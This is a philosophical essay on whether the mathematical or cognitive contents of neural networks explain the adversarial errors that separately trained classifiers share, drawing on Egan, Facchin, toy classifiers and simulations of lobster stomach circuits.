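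Matthen's main argument is that cognitive content explains what people do. Someone who reaches for a ball cups their hand, and will also do so if the lighting makes something else look like a ball. Facts about the environment explain why treating things that look like this as balls usually works. But Matthen thinks that to explain why the person cups their hand, we should say that they take the thing to be a ball. Egan can reply that the same pattern of light causes the same internal state, which causes the same movement, and that the theory proper covers all of this. They would then disagree about whether a causal account leaves out something that an explanation of behaviour should include.

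In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies argue that scientists cannot find the vehicles without cognitive content. Experimenters look for a neural signal that varies with something they care about, such as the start of a cue, and provisionally take the signal to represent it. As they refine this guess, they may change their minds about what the vehicle is, moving for instance from the firing rate of one cell to the joint activity of many. Mace and Roskies therefore think it artificial to place content outside the theory. They allow that a finished theory might describe everything in causal terms, but object that such a description would ignore how scientists arrive at the theory.

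In her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees that theorists have to look for such an experimental variable. In 2020 she had answered a similar objection from William Bechtel, whose example was place cells, neurons that fire when a rat is in a particular location. Egan replied that calling them representations of a location guided the research, but that the achievement was discovering what makes the cells fire and how they affect the rat's behaviour. This distinction between finding a vehicle and describing it is reasonable, but it is less helpful if two scientists who start from different contents end up with different vehicles and both can predict the behaviour.

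Artificial networks have a version of this problem, even though researchers can record every activation. Researchers still have to decide whether the vehicles are single units, groups of units or directions in activation space, and they often prefer candidates that match something recognisable, such as commas or medical texts. Sparse autoencoders produce candidate directions without anyone naming a content first, but many of those directions change with the autoencoder's own seed. If these directions are the vehicles, the realisation function for a single network can depend on which autoencoder a researcher uses.

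## Whether contents that vary with the seed can explain behaviour that does not

Egan thinks the mathematical contents of a system's states help explain what the system does. Facchin argues that they sometimes cannot, because classifiers with different contents make the same mistakes. He points to adversarial examples, which are altered pictures that fool one classifier and often fool others too.

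### The argument from shared mistakes

Facchin starts from Egan's own example, in which a hand overshoots a cup because the brain's motor system miscalculated the vector from the hand to the cup. He points out that such miscalculations explain a whole pattern of failures. The more the calculated vector exceeds the right one, the worse the overshoot. If only one component is too large, the hand goes too far in that direction, and if the vector is too short, the hand stops before it reaches the cup. He thinks the contents would explain nothing if they did not correlate with the failures in some such way.

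He then turns to deep classifiers. One can set out his argument as follows:

1. Mathematical contents explain a pattern of successes and failures only if they correlate with it systematically.
2. Different classifiers have different mathematical contents. This is true even of retrained networks, because they end up with different parameters.
3. An adversarial example that fools one classifier is likely to fool others in the same way.
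4. The same errors therefore occur with different contents, so the contents do not explain the errors.

Most of the classifiers he has in mind also differ in design, for example in their number of layers. Retrained networks are the extreme case because they differ only in their seed.

Facchin also argues that a description of the computed function is not enough to explain a classifier's behaviour, because if it were, researchers should have expected adversarial examples. They already knew that a classifier takes in a vector and computes a probability for each label, but adversarial examples surprised them, and they still disagreed about the cause when he wrote.

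The errors matter to cognitive science because deep classifiers are among the best models of how people recognise objects, yet adversarial examples seldom fool people (though they may under time pressure). Facchin thinks the existing explanations rely on cognitive contents, which Egan treats as a gloss. Facchin concludes only that mathematical contents and facts about the environment are not always enough to explain behaviour.

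### Correlation within one network and across many

The correlation in the cup example holds across many reaches by one person. The connections in that person's brain stay roughly the same from one reach to the next, so they cannot correlate with the overshoot, but the calculated vector varies. Similarly, a single classifier gives a wrong label exactly when a wrong label gets the highest score. But Facchin says that identical errors should go with identical or "relevantly similar" contents in *different* classifiers. The cup example doesn't support that demand, since two people can overshoot by the same amount even if their brains calculate the vector in different ways.

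Even if we accept the demand, classifiers with different parameters may still meet it. Suppose three classifiers each take a picture of four pixels, with values from −1 (black) to 1 (white). Each multiplies the pixels by its weights, adds the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. All three give the picture (0.6, 0, 0.3, 0) a score of 0.3. We then change every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the score of one classifier, P.

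| Classifier | Weights | Agreement with P | Original score | Score after altering by 0.1 | Score after altering by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 1, −1, 1 | 4 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Q | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| R | 1, −1, −1, −1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A classifier's agreement with P is the sum of the products of its weights and the matching weights of P. An alteration of size $\epsilon$ lowers a classifier's score by $\epsilon$ times this agreement. The larger alteration therefore fools both P and Q, although their weights differ, and leaves R's score unchanged. The errors correlate with the weights across all three classifiers, but seeing this requires comparing the weights by their agreement with P.

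In a deep network, the slopes of the score with respect to each pixel play the role of these weights, at least for small alterations. Reordering the hidden units does not change the slopes. Two networks can therefore have matching slopes even when their parameter lists look unrelated, so different parameters do not show that the networks share nothing relevant.

One can also find out what explains an error without comparing networks, by changing part of a network and seeing whether its answer changes. When both inputs are on, the exclusive-or network A outputs 0 because its second hidden unit is on, and switching that unit off changes the output to 1. In B, both hidden units are off for the same input, and switching either one on changes the output to 1. The hidden values differ between the two networks but affect the output in both. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams,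 Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes such interventions as a common way to infer what a component does. It adds that a key virtue of mechanistic explanations is to show how one might change or control a behaviour. An explanation can do this even if it applies to only one network.

### What the surprise shows

"It computes a probability for each label" describes a kind of function that every classifier computes, including any that adversarial examples would never fool, so nobody could have predicted the errors from this description. The particular function that a classifier computes depends on its parameters, and anyone who has those can predict its answer to any altered picture. People who make adversarial examples often use the parameters in this way to calculate which alteration will cause an error.

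Facchin's point is still a problem for Egan. She holds that a mathematical description explains a system's behaviour by bringing it under a function that scientists already understand, such as subtraction. For a trained image classifier, there are two candidates for that function. One is the correct labelling of pictures, which people understand. But a network that computed it would make no errors, and a real classifier can err without malfunctioning. The other is the function that the classifier actually computes, including all its errors. People can calculate the values of this function but have no independent grasp of it. This is a better objection to Egan than the variation between seeds, because it would remain even if every training run ended with the same parameters.

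### Which contents vary, and how much behaviour is shared

Whether retrained networks differ in their mathematical contents depends on what counts as content. Facchin counts the parameters. A and A′ then have different contents, because their hidden units are in a different order, even though they give the same output for every input. By his reasoning, their parameters could not explain anything that either network does. That is hard to believe, since changing one of A's weights can easily change its output. The example suggests that his argument should ignore differences that are only relabelling.

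Many differences between seeds involve more than relabelling. Networks that learn modular addition choose different frequencies, and A and B group their inputs differently. Retrained image classifiers, though, seem to share their main directions and the rough layout of their categories. This agreement could explain shared errors, but only if the errors depend on the parts that agree. An adversarial alteration may instead work through a low-variance direction that has little effect on scores such as CKA. The interference between features that Stevinson and colleagues describe is a better candidate. Their explanation, which appeared after Facchin first wrote, refers to angles between vectors.

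What networks share close to the output explains less about their behaviour. A and B both combine their hidden values into a single number that is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. Saying that both networks output 0 for the input 11 because this number is 0 nearly repeats the output, and it leaves out how each network computed the number.

The shared errors are also less uniform than Facchin suggests when he contrasts a "tight and clear" pattern of errors with contents that vary at will. Waseda and colleagues found that networks fooled by the same picture sometimes gave different wrong answers, and Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer. These results don't refute Facchin, since he says only that transfer is likely, but we still need to explain which examples transfer to which networks. Differences in parameters can explain this, but contents that are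 the same in every run cannot. In the three-classifier example, the smaller alteration fools only P because Q's weights only partly match P's.

Ordinary errors vary even more. In Jordan's experiment, 36.2% of the runs classified one difficult picture correctly and the rest did not. Let $T$ stand for everything that the runs had in common, such as the training data and the architecture. Let $e_\theta(x)$ be 1 if a network with final parameters $\theta$ gets the picture $x$ wrong, and 0 if it gets it right. Then

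$$\Pr(\text{error on } x \mid T) = \sum_\theta \Pr(\theta \mid T)\, e_\theta(x)$$

For this picture the sum is about 0.638. The term $e_\theta(x)$, which depends only on a run's parameters, explains why that particular run got the picture wrong. Explaining why nearly two thirds of the runs got it wrong requires showing why training so often leads to parameters that give the wrong answer, which the parameters of a single run cannot show.

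Facchin is therefore right that a list of one network's weights does not explain why such networks tend to err in the same way, but wrong to conclude that the weights fail to explain why that network erred.

### Pegs, pigeons and the right amount of detail

Philosophers call this problem multiple realisation, in which systems with different parts can have the same higher-level property and behave alike because of it. In the 1970s, Hilary Putnam illustrated it with a board that has a square hole and a round hole, each an inch across, and a rigid cubical peg slightly less than an inch wide. The peg goes through the square hole but not the round one. One could in principle deduce this from the positions and forces of all the atoms, but Putnam thought such a deduction would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all. The peg doesn't go through the round hole because it is rigid and the diagonal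 of its face, at nearly 1.4 inches, is too long. Any rigid peg of that shape and size would behave the same way, however its atoms were arranged.

By analogy, the parameters correspond to the atoms, and the explanation of a shared error should mention only what the networks that make it have in common. Stephen Yablo made the idea more exact in 1992 with his account of proportional causes. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet colour was enough to make the pigeon peck, but it would have pecked at crimson too. The triangle's redness is the better candidate for the cause, because it is enough for the effect and includes no unnecessary detail.

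Q's exact weights are like the scarlet in Yablo's example. They are enough to produce Q's error under the larger alteration, but other weights would have produced it too. Any classifier of this kind that starts with a score of 0.3 will make the error if its agreement with P exceeds 1.5, because 0.2 times 1.5 is 0.3. Agreement above 1.5 is therefore a more proportional cause than Q's exact weights, but it is still a mathematical property of the weights. Yablo's principle favours a less detailed description over a more detailed one, but it gives no reason to prefer cognitive contents to mathematical ones.

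The right amount of detail also depends on the effect being explained. Explaining why Q's score fell to exactly −0.1 requires saying that the agreement was 2, because "above 1.5" is too vague. Explaining why the network ranked "leopard" just ahead of "cheetah" for one picture may require details that no other run shares.

Elliott Sober defended lower-level explanations against Putnam in 1999. In his view, an explanation that mentions only the peg's shape covers more cases, while one that describes its atoms tells us more about each case, and which is better depends on what someone wants to know. Multiple realisation shows that the atomic explanation is less general, but not that the atoms fail to explain why this peg got stuck.

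Williams and colleagues take a similar view of neural networks. They defend explanatory pluralism, the idea that scientists need several overlapping models for different purposes, and they doubt that a network has one true division into parts. Someone who wants to control a model's outputs may need to divide it differently from someone who wants to know how it generalises.

Sober's defence works well for a single network, but explaining each of a hundred runs separately leaves out why the networks agree. Suppose they all classify the same altered image of a dog as a cat. Each network's weights would explain its own error, but the match between the errors would still look like a coincidence. To explain the match, we need either a property that all the networks share or a common cause that made them alike.

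### Twenty million lobster circuits

Biologists have studied a similar problem in a small group of nerve cells that controls part of the lobster's stomach. The cells produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three kinds of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order: a pacemaker group, then a neuron called LP, then the PY neurons. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely a circuit's parameters must be set to produce this rhythm.

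They simulated a simplified circuit with one model neuron of each kind and seven synapses, the connections through which neurons affect each other. They had five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which makes 150 combinations. Four of the synapses could have five strengths and the other three could have six, from no connection to one strong enough to override the receiving neuron's own activity. That gives $5^4 \times 6^3 = 135{,}000$ settings of the synapses for each combination of neurons, and they simulated every one. They also measured 15 features of the rhythm in 99 lobsters, such as the length of each burst, and counted a circuit as realistic if it was within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average on every feature.

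| Circuits | Number | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| Realistic on all 15 features as well | 452,516 | 2.2% |

All 150 combinations of neurons could produce a realistic rhythm. In one pair of circuits with very similar activity, all the parameters that Prinz and colleagues compared differed by a factor of three or more. They also chose a fast, a medium and a slow rhythm, and found 534, 633 and 207 circuits, respectively, that matched them to within 10% on all 15 features. In these groups, most synapses still varied over the whole range.

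More recent models show the same thing. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports that seven of the 15 parameters in a set of circuits with similar rhythms covered more than 94% of the allowed range.

Contents can differ and still explain similar behaviour, as the strengths of the synapses do for the pyloric rhythm. Nearly 98% of the simulated circuits failed to produce a realistic rhythm, so the parameters matter. The synapse from LP to PY was stronger than 3 nanosiemens (a unit of conductance) in only 0.1% of the realistic circuits and never exceeded 30, although the simulations tested strengths up to 100. The length of the cycle depended largely on which pacemaker the circuit had.

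The order of the bursts depends on a relation between several synapses. The pacemaker silences both LP and PY, and each fires when it recovers. The pacemaker can silence them through a fast synapse, whose effect wears off quickly, or through a slow one. In the realistic circuits, LP tended to have a strong fast synapse and a weak slow one, while PY usually had a strong slow one, so LP recovered first. Prinz and colleagues note that experiments on real lobsters had suggested the same arrangement. The fast synapse to PY shows no pattern on its own, since all six of its strengths were about equally common. Parameters that seem to vary freely when examined one at a time can still jointly explain a shared behaviour, as the weights of P and Q do.

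Circuits with similar rhythms can also differ in ways that matter later. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* calls this cryptic variability and notes that a disturbance, such as injecting current, can reveal it. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* tests how well each of 100 models with different parameters but similar output withstands changes to its parameters. Unfamiliar inputs can similarly reveal differences between neural network training runs that had looked alike, as happened with McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT. Adversarial examples are unusual among unfamiliar inputs because separately trained networks often still agree on them.

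Prinz and colleagues kept only the circuits that produced the rhythm, so those circuits were bound to share it. Training similarly adjusts classifiers until they are accurate, which explains why retrained classifiers all are. The comparison is weaker for shared errors. Nobody trains classifiers to label an altered image of a dog as a cat, so their agreement on that error needs more explanation than the circuits' shared rhythm.

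### Explaining a network by how it was trained

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argued in 2019 that a neural network may be easier to understand through the rules that produce it than through its finished weights. A programmer can define and train an image classifier in fewer than a hundred lines of code, but the trained network has millions of weights. They suggest that neuroscientists should likewise pay more attention to how brains develop and learn.

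This approach suits retrained networks because, by definition, they share their data, architecture and loss function. If nearly all runs behave the same way, something in these shared conditions must make that behaviour likely. This explanation also gives all the errors a common cause, whereas a hundred separate lists of weights would leave their agreement a coincidence.

Training conditions explain less about a single network. If someone copied a trained network's weights into a new network, the copy would make the same errors without being trained. So once we know the weights, the training history adds no information about what the network will do. The history explains why the network has weights of that sort, and the weights explain its behaviour. These explanations cover different stages of one causal chain, so they do not compete.

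Retraining alone also cannot show which of the shared conditions matters, because they all stay the same from run to run, so one has to vary them. Ilyas and colleagues varied the data with their relabelled pictures, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* varied the training method. Together, their results suggest that the shared errors depend on both the data and what the networks are trained to do with it. Subliminal learning shows that the starting weights can matter too.

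Facchin considers a version of this explanation when he asks whether Egan could appeal to the environment. He says that a classifier's only contact with the world is its input data, and that adversarial examples still transfer between networks with different training sets. He takes this as evidence that the environment doesn't explain the errors. But Szegedy and colleagues tested transfer by training networks on separate halves of one collection of handwritten digits. The halves contained different pictures with much the same patterns, so the patterns could still explain the shared errors.

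Ilyas and colleagues' definitions refer to just such patterns. Suppose there are two classes, with the label $y$ equal to 1 or −1. A feature is any function $f$ that gives a picture $x$ a number. Leaving out the exact thresholds, a feature is useful if on average it has the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst alteration $\delta$ from some permitted set $\Delta$:

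$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \, y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A network that relies on useful features that are not robust does well on ordinary pictures and badly on altered ones. The presence of such features in a source of pictures is a fact about the pictures and their labels, and one can state it without saying that any network represents anything. Egan could therefore count it as part of the environment, as she does the fact that sharp changes in light usually mark the boundary of an object. On that reading, Ilyas and colleagues' explanation fits her account.

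Facchin disagrees because he thinks this explanation brings in cognitive contents indirectly. The definition of a feature is meant to capture the ordinary idea of representing a notable property of a thing. The set $\Delta$ also reflects which pictures people find alike, which probably depends on how people represent them. He is right that $\Delta$ reflects a human standard, but that standard explains why people find the errors strange, not why the network makes them. The network would give the same answer if people could see every alteration clearly. Egan argues in her *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies* that attributions of content depend partly on theorists' interests, and that this is why she treats them as a gloss. The choice of $\Delta$ seems to be a good example of this dependence.

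### Whether cognitive contents do any better

Facchin's other example of an explanation is from the psychologists Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone, who showed people adversarial pictures in 2019 and asked them to guess which label a machine would give. Their guesses were correct well above chance. Zhou and Firestone suggest that people can tell the difference between looking *like* a tiger, as a plush toy does, and looking as if it *is* a tiger, and that networks cannot. This explanation does describe how networks represent things in the world. However, people can only guess a machine's label from what they can see, so it is unclear how the explanation would extend to alterations invisible to people, which are the ones that puzzled researchers most.

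Facchin presents these explanations only as examples and doesn't claim that they are the best. The more general question is whether cognitive contents can pass the test that he thinks mathematical contents fail. To pass, they would have to correlate with the errors across networks with different seeds.

If cognitive contents belong to single hidden units, they probably vary with the seed as much as the parameters do. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, considers the idea that every unit in a network helps to represent every content. Repeating the training would then change what each unit contributes, so he concludes that the content of a unit is "far from invariant and highly contingent". This is somewhat too strong for real networks, because Gurnee and colleagues found a few neurons that recur across seeds. But most units could not have a cognitive content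 that the networks share, so by Facchin's reasoning their contents would not explain the errors that the networks share.

Perhaps the contents depend on something outside the network. Cappelen and Dever (2021) defend this view, which philosophers call externalism, in *Making AI Intelligible*. They hold that finding out what an AI system's output means requires looking at external factors, such as the history that connects the system to things in the world, rather than at its internal computations. The outputs of two stop-sign detectors with the same history could then mean the same thing, whatever their weights. This makes cognitive content stable across seeds, but content that is the same in every network cannot explain why only some of them err. If P, Q and R had the same training and the answer "cat" means the same in each, that shared meaning cannot explain why the larger alteration fools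 P and Q but not R.

External content does determine whether an answer is a mistake. Cappelen and Dever point out that an adversarial picture causes a misclassification only if the system was detecting stop signs. Otherwise, the picture just reveals which property the system had been responding to. They imagine this as an enormously complicated property of the pixels that happened to coincide with stop signs in the training pictures.

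Facchin's argument may also apply if this property is itself the content. Cappelen and Dever note that two systems trained on the same data, with some randomness in the process, can treat new cases slightly differently. They infer that the systems detect different properties, which might even be radically different and only happen to agree on most of the cases tested so far. If so, contents of this kind would vary between retrained networks that behave almost alike.

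One solution is to describe the contents less exactly. We might say that all the fooled networks respond to the same faint texture that usually goes with cats, even if each responds to a slightly different version of it. That content could be both common to the fooled networks and relevant to their errors. But a defender of mathematical contents can describe them less exactly too, as in the case of the agreement between P and Q. Variation between seeds therefore gives no reason to prefer one kind of content to the other.

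Facchin has another argument for cognitive contents that doesn't depend on comparing networks. If someone's brain miscalculates the square root of 75, this explains why they failed to grasp a cup only if the number stands for something relevant, such as the cup's distance. But if the number stands for the distance, it is hard to see why we should say that the brain represents only the number. Egan can answer that the state carrying the number normally varies with the distance and controls the arm, and that these facts are enough to explain the failure.

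Mace and Roskies suspect that Egan's view must become either a full realism about representation or a pragmatism that covers the vehicles as well as their contents. A pragmatist of this kind could say that whether two retrained networks share a content depends on our purposes. An engineer who wants to repair one network would describe its states in enough detail to change them, while a psychologist who wants to know why such networks are fooled when people are not would look for a description that fits every run.
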